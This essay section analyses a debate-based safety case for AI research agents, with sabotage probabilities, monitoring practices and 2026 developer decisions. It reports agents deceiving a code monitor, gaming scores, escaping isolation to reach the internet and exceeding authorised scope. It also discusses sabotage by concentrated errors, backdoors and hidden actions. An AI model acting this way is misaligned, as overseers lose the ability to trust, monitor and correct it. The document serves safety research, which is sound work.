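The argument compares two numbers. The developer estimates Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would amount to successful sabotage, and then calculates how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. Buhl and colleagues give no figures. Suppose that a run contains 1,000 actions and that errors are independent. The chance of at least Z errors in a run is then:

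| Bad actions needed (Z) | Error rate of 0.1% | Error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 54% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 97% |
| 3 | 8% | 99.7% |

If ten bad actions are needed, an agent with a 0.1% error rate almost never takes that many, because the average run contains only one. At a 1% error rate, the average run contains ten, and more than half of all runs contain at least ten.

Because the result is so sensitive to the error rate, a developer needs a very precise estimate of it. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that the rate is 0.1% but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is really 1%. The overall chance of sabotage in a run is then about 1 in 185. This is about 50,000 times what it would be if the rate were known to be 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the rate is higher. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for ε, which is the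 right approach, but the answer will usually depend mostly on the small chance that the error rate is much higher than expected.

### Errors that the agent can place

The small figure also depends on the errors being independent, which an adversary's wouldn't be. Over 1,000 runs, the agent takes a million actions, and at an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 of them are bad. If these were scattered at random, they would almost certainly sabotage no runs. But if the agent can put ten in each of 100 runs, it sabotages a tenth of the runs at the same error rate.

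Without independence, the developer can say only that the share of sabotaged runs is at most

nε / Z = (1,000 × 0.001) / 10 = 10%,

where n is the number of actions in a run. To get back to 1 in 10 million from this formula, the error rate would have to be one in a billion actions instead of one in a thousand. No debate experiment has come anywhere near that.

Resetting the datacentre after each run is meant to keep the runs separate. Buhl and colleagues point out that the agent might interfere with the reset, and that the runs might coordinate without any contact because they all use the same model. If the model is disposed to be honest except when asked to evaluate a safety method, each copy will behave this way without knowing what the others did.

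But a developer could notice a rule like this by measuring errors separately by topic. If all 100 sabotaged runs were about safety methods, the error rate on that topic would be 1%, ten times the overall rate. This is a partial remedy at best, because the developer has to think of the right topic and be able to check enough answers in it. Error rates by topic would still be much better evidence than a single average.

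### Stronger agents and misleading papers

Buhl and colleagues list other ways in which their fourth claim could fail. For example, online training could make the agent more capable, so that it finds ways to sabotage research in fewer steps. In the table, if Z falls from ten to three while the error rate stays at 0.1%, the chance of sabotage in a run rises from 1 in 10 million to 8%. The safety argument could therefore still fail as the agent becomes more capable, even if the developer meets every target for honesty.

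Capabilities also grow when a company replaces one model with the next. In November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to such tasks. If it extends to finding ways around safeguards, an estimate of Z will go out of date faster than it used to.

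The agent could also mislead people without making any errors that debate would count. A model like the one Pfau described, which steers researchers away from a research direction over many queries, could have an ε of zero. Debating the agent's actions inside the datacentre might catch some of this, and Buhl and colleagues suggest additional measures against suspicious correlations between papers written far apart.

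Resets don't fully prevent this either, because the papers leave the datacentre and people remember them. Researchers who have read forty papers in favour of a method will ask different questions in the next run. Christiano considered a similar possibility in 2021. He wrote that even if any big change took thousands of days and many tiny steps, things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand.

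The research setting can still be low-stakes despite these objections. An agent has few ways to do quick and permanent damage from an offline datacentre that releases one paper every 12 hours to people who replicate the important results. But the objections do show that low stakes have to come mostly from how people handle the papers, which is hard to judge from the error rate alone.

### Two ideas for high-stakes settings

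Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that early systems, used under careful conditions, could be low-stakes and do the alignment research needed to make later ones safe. They also suggest two ways to extend the argument but are far from confident in either.

The first is to apply something like online training to actions the agent is only considering. The agent proposes an action, the debate takes place before the agent acts, and the company updates the model on the result. A proposal to delete the backups then does no harm unless the agent carries it out. Buhl and colleagues think the agent could reduce the expected loss further by generating many candidates for each step. They say this might repair the claim that the error rate doesn't drift, but would only partly repair the claim about harm.

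Debate would fall short because some bad proposals would still get through. If it picks the best of twenty proposals and one has a flaw that judges can't see, the flawed one may well win, especially if the agent designed it to. Having more candidates helps against ordinary mistakes but could do harm when a flaw makes a proposal more attractive to the judge.

The second idea is to reuse evidence that the sketch already needs. For example, a method for finding "bad contexts", which would help to rule out exploration hacking, might also let developers build training data that closely resembles deployment, so that the model encounters fewer unfamiliar situations later. And if a theorem showed that a model makes very few errors, Buhl and colleagues think we should take seriously the possibility that it is broadly trying to do what people want. They also find it plausible that people make fewer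 mistakes about serious matters than about trivial ones, in which case the remaining errors would be mostly harmless.

That last hope is reasonable for an honest system that sometimes makes mistakes. But the sketch's calculation assumes an adversary that saves its errors for where they do the most damage, and a developer can't rely on both assumptions at once. Evidence that the worst errors are the easiest to catch would help a great deal. Researchers could look for it by planting serious and trivial flaws in research papers and comparing how often debate finds each kind.

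### How companies used research agents in 2026

The setting in the sketch is small and closed, but figures Anthropic published in September 2026 describe something much larger. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude models led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

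About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions in August. That is about 1,000 decisions a day per agent, so the imagined run of 1,000 actions is close to one agent's day. The company had the equivalent of about 30,000 such runs every day.

At that scale, if the error rate were 0.1% and a run needed ten bad actions to go badly wrong, independent errors would cause one such run about every ten months. If a model could concentrate its errors, up to 3,000 runs a day could go badly wrong. These figures aren't estimates of the danger at Anthropic, because real sabotage may need many more than ten actions, or far fewer. But a low failure rate per run gives little reassurance to a company that has so many runs.

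Anthropic doesn't use debate to check these decisions. An automated monitor checks each action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. This monitoring is closer to the first idea for high-stakes settings than to online training, because the check comes before the action. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases.

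The share of actions blocked is not an error rate, because some blocked actions were probably harmless and nobody can count the bad ones the monitor missed. If all 21,000 blocked actions were bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad actions missed about 2,300 in August, and one that catches half missed 21,000. A safety case needs the number missed, which a company can estimate only by planting bad actions and seeing how many the monitor catches.

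Debating every decision would take much more compute. At nine extra model calls per decision, a billion decisions a month would require nine billion extra calls. A company that wanted the sketch's guarantee at this scale would need to use less compute per debate, run fewer agents, or debate larger units of action.

Anthropic's agents also do a different kind of work from the agent in the sketch, which can affect the world only through a paper. They do engineering as well as research, and a change to a company's software can take effect without anyone reading a paper first. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covers eight pathways to harm, while Buhl and colleagues cover three. The eight include poisoning the training data of future models and planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. Neither of these fits the low-stakes definition well, because retraining today's agent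 would not undo the damage to its successor.

Anthropic makes a related point about ρ. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the company says that individual agents rarely misbehave, but that the consequences of one decision could grow as automation increases.

Isolation and complete monitoring, which the sketch assumes, are also hard to achieve. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI broke into outside systems, an incident Ghaffary also mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, according to thezvi's guide to it, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Such cases are evidence against assuming that a company will run the deployment described in its safety case,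 but not against debate as a training method. Because the actual deployment may differ from the one described, Buhl and colleagues recommend regular outside checks that the two match.

Anthropic's assessment of the risk has also risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Neither report relies on debate, but they are the closest real examples of the document that Buhl and colleagues sketched, and Anthropic treats some of its models' work as high-stakes.

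### Objections to alignment safety cases

Some critics think the whole approach to AI safety cases is wrong. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare them with safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers have written them for decades. In those industries, a safety case begins with design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because the developer has found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that successful tests are only one part of the argument.

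They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They also argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing the record of such cases in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods behind that record. Those methods include keeping a log of hazards, reducing each one as far as practicable, and naming a person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

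Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the debate sketch. Its central evidence is about how the developer trained the model, and online training continues for as long as people use the model. Feakins and colleagues list debate training as possible evidence in their own model safety case. Other parts of the criticism do apply, because the sketch starts from a model that already exists and has no step at which the developer might decide to build a less dangerous one. The fourth claim also depends on what counts as an "unacceptable" outcome, but the sketch doesn't establish who decides that.

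Ryan Greenblatt has a different complaint, that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his complaint is really about the AI versions of safety cases. Bowen and colleagues took safety cases to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues similarly reply that in safety engineering, evaluation continues after release.

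This reply depends on developers writing the better kind of document. METR has reached a similar conclusion through its own work with AI companies. It assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In its *June 2026 progress report*, it called periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessing one model at its public release. Internal agents can do harm before any public release, so a safety case written for the release may come too late.

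METR's reviews also show some of the ways such arguments fail in practice. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". ETV Bharat reports that METR later compared the public August report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how fast progress was accelerating.

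Anthropic then redacted METR's published report, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A safety case for a research agent would rest on the same kind of internal data, so outsiders might have to take much of it on trust.

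## Whether developers would accept a restricted system

A developer could use the restricted system only inside the company, for alignment research, and apply the results to the unrestricted systems it sells. The restricted system would then not have to compete for customers. UK AISI hopes to use honest systems this way, but warns that an AI doing research could be "honest but wrong".

The plan works only if debate can check enough of alignment research, the work finishes before rivals deploy dangerous systems, and the findings apply to systems trained without debate. Otherwise, developers would have to restrict the systems they sell. Some developers accepted delays for safety in 2026, but a permanent restriction is a much greater sacrifice than a delay.

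### Agents that already do alignment research

AI agents can already do one kind of alignment research well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten faults in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

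1. The agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper, which it can't revise after seeing the result.
2. One monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checks that the code matches the paper.
3. The agent trains the faulty model for about half an hour on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agents share the result and the code.

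The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, which penalises a method that does poorly on any one of them. For example, shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%.

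The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, and averaged 59% over the ten faults. For every fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

The team also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours per idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, excluding GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

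The people could not test and revise their ideas, however, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In Anthropic's published figures for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The same caution applies to those figures because they compare the average of the agents' best ideas with the average human idea.

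### How much of the research debate could check

Chen and colleagues checked the agents' work with benchmarks rather than debate. They could do this because they had chosen faults that already had benchmarks. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, makes this limit clearer. So the experiment shows that a useful part of alignment research is checkable, but debate may not be needed for that part.

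Debate would add more where there is no benchmark. Checking whether an agent's code does what its paper describes is a promising use, because a critic could point to the line that differs. A review of the agents' records found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved the code, for instance by disguising a plan to imitate a benchmark. A second model rewarded for exposing such tricks might well catch more of them.

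Deciding what to measure and what the results mean for the next model is much harder. In the experiment, people decided what to measure by choosing the faults and benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the end product of such research as an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. Ten papers might support that assessment but all depend on the same theory of how models behave, in which case their errors would be correlated.

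The corrected version of prover-estimator debate allows for correlated errors only by assuming the worst case. Suppose that each of the ten papers has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the assessment is right unless at least five of them are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the assessment is wrong is about 1 in 16,000. If the errors may be correlated in any way, the developer can say only that the chance is at most 10%, which is far too high for a model that could cause a catastrophe. To justify a lower figure, the debaters would have to establish how the errors are related, which is a question of judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight protocols don't handle correlated errors satisfactorily. It also points out that these protocols assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each subtask, while experts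 may disagree about how relevant an experiment is.

AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. A critic could explain this problem in one sentence, so debate is well suited to it. But a critic with the same weights as the agent might overlook the file name for the same reason the agent chose it.

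These limits would matter less if people kept making the larger judgements themselves. But the plan is to hand agents more of the research as they become more capable, and debate is least able to check the judgements that people would hand over last.

### Whether the research finishes in time

The agents' speed is the best reason to think the research could finish in time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say alignment has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This problem, like debate, is part of scalable oversight, so agents can work on at least some oversight methods when people supply a way to score the results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether such help could let alignment research keep up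 with capabilities.

Quick feedback made much of this speed possible. In the experiment on ten faults, each agent typically tried about 30 methods in two days. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on a task for three days, 30 rounds of testing would take 90 days. The company could run more tests at once, but the agents would learn less from one round before starting the next. Chen and colleagues expect feedback on harder faults to be similarly slow, and worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

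Agents also can't optimise for a benchmark that doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to it, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited access. People had to notice these failures before anyone could turn them into a well-defined research problem.

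A developer who insisted on debate would also have to wait until debate training was ready. Nobody has the exploration guarantee that the safety case sketch requires, while agents running on an ordinary Claude model are already doing this research. A restricted system would have to compete with those agents inside the company even if it were never sold. Researchers who can get tested fixes from an unrestricted agent today have little reason to wait for a system that declines some of their questions.

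Developers would have more reason to wait if they suspected the unrestricted agent of sabotage. Benchmarks and monitors offer some protection against well-defined faults, so debate would be most useful for less well-defined research, where sabotage is harder to notice. But debate also has the most trouble finding stable arguments in that kind of research. The middle position therefore depends on a substantial amount of research being too loosely defined for benchmarks but definite enough for debate.

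### Whether the findings transfer

The company also needs fixes that work on its next, more capable model. In the main experiment, the selected methods kept their benefits on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger than those the agents had worked on. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that uses simulated conversations to provoke it. This is encouraging, but the largest of those models had only 14 billion parameters.

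A second experiment came closer to what a company would do. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet on Epoch AI's capability index. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and raised Opus's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

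This shows that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, though the capability gap was small and the early version had already received some training on alignment data. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, but here Sonnet optimised for Petri scores and the final comparison used Petri too. The researchers haven't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

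If such results hold up, the alignment tax could be very low. The open Tülu 3 project used about 300,000 preference pairs, 125 times the 2,400 examples used for Sonnet. Any company could afford to collect the smaller number. Rivals could then adopt the fix without restricting what their systems answer, as supporters of the middle position hope.

But the fixes in the main experiment may have made the models less useful. All ten selected methods lowered the score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. They still passed the side-effects test because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The drops could be partly noise, but a fall in all ten cases looks more like a real loss of performance.

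The larger problem is that fixing deception on a benchmark doesn't make a system trustworthy on questions nobody can check. The deception benchmarks test whether a model says things it seems to know are false, so they can't show that a confident forecast about a research direction is wrong. By reducing deception, the middle position could make unrestricted systems safer and still leave their answers to such questions untrustworthy. Narrow debate avoids this problem by declining to answer them.

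### What developers gave up in 2026

If research by restricted systems can't make unrestricted ones safe, developers would have to accept restrictions on their products. In 2026 they gave mixed signals about how much they would give up for safety.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy is close to a direct statement of the competition argument, from a company that takes the risks seriously.

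OpenAI has paused work more than once. After its agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, the company stopped many research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold then. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

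Another pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training and internal use on 1 October. During the pause, teams of agents that OpenAI had set to attack its defences found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed.

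The company also shelved a product launch, at least for a time. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for release in October but hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a larger sacrifice than pausing training, because customers were waiting for the model and competitors could sell them something else.

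In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps need rivals to take part. The essay is good evidence that a developer may want to slow down but doesn't want to do so alone.

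### Delays and lasting limits

These events refute the simplest version of the competition argument, that no developer ever gives up anything for safety. But a company that delays a release can still hope to sell an unrestricted product afterwards, while a limit on what a product may answer lasts as long as the company sells it. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, remained committed to making advanced capabilities broadly available despite the pause.

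Limiting a model's answers can cost a developer far more than briefly delaying its release. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day. Delaying it for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses, would cost $250 million once. If a limit on its answers lost the company that $10 million every day, it would cost $3.65 billion a year. A short delay could also lose customers permanently, but customers would have a reason to leave for as long as the limit lasted.

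OpenAI requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing that it monitors. This is much better evidence about debate than a pause is, because debate would also add computing for as long as the company used it. It suggests that a developer might accept the extra computing for debate training if it trusted the results. But monitoring doesn't leave customers' questions unanswered, as a restricted system would.

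The closest existing limits are refusals of dangerous requests. Companies sell systems that won't help people make weapons or attack computers, and they keep these limits even when some customers object. These systems refuse because a correct answer could do harm, but under narrow debate a system would decline harmless requests, such as choosing which of two experiments to run first, because nobody could tell whether its answer was correct. No major developer appears to have adopted a lasting limit of that kind.

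A company would also be less likely to see why it needed one. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins and escapes that it could investigate and partly repair. Bad advice about which research to fund produces no comparable incident, so the errors that narrow debate is supposed to prevent would put much less pressure on a company than the events that made one stop training in 2026.

A much better test of the competition argument than another pause would be to offer business customers a choice between an unrestricted system and one that declines or marks uncheckable questions. The company could measure how many customers chose the restricted version, how much they would pay for it, and whether their choice changed after they compared the results of their decisions.

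### Rules that would bind every developer

A developer would find a restriction easier to accept if its rivals had to accept it too. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities, and that it would support state laws until Congress acted. Such rules could prevent a competitor from gaining an advantage by skipping the required work.

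Existing rules mostly concern how developers manage risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) explains how the company meets emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can demand information about such a model, evaluate it, fine its developer and restrict its sale.

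Companies can also agree to rules with no legal penalty for breaking them, as six technology companies did on 29 September 2026 when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It may still help, since an auditor could expose a company that falsely claimed to be careful, but it can't force a reluctant rival to bear the same costs.

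Required safety cases could go further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigations.

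Debate would fit awkwardly into a safety case of this kind. The argument that debate makes a system honest applies only once training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium. A safety case for continuing training also has to cover the earlier period, when the debaters may be capable of harm but haven't yet learned to play well. Isolation and monitoring would have to protect people during training, though debate could support a later decision to deploy the system.

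None of these laws or proposals appears to prescribe debate or to limit a system to checkable questions, so each developer can choose the cheapest evidence that a regulator or auditor will accept. If tests and monitoring are enough, a developer that uses narrow debate loses the value of the answers its system declines to give, while its rivals don't. A rule would remove that disadvantage only if it required evidence of honesty on every kind of question for which a company sells its system. Developers would then have to find a way to check the answers that narrow debate leaves out, show that honesty on checkable questions carries over to them, or stop offering them.

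Such a demand would be hard to enforce, because the regulator would also need to know when an answer was checkable. An outside assessor may not even see everything that a company's agents do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

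Rules about products could also miss the systems that matter most to the middle position. OpenAI applies the risk process in its governance framework to the covered models it releases, but to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A research agent used only inside the company could cause harm without getting around oversight, for example by giving honest but mistaken advice about how to align the next model. A rule that put rivals at the same disadvantage would have to cover that agent too, since a company could otherwise sell a restricted system while using an unrestricted one to design its successor.
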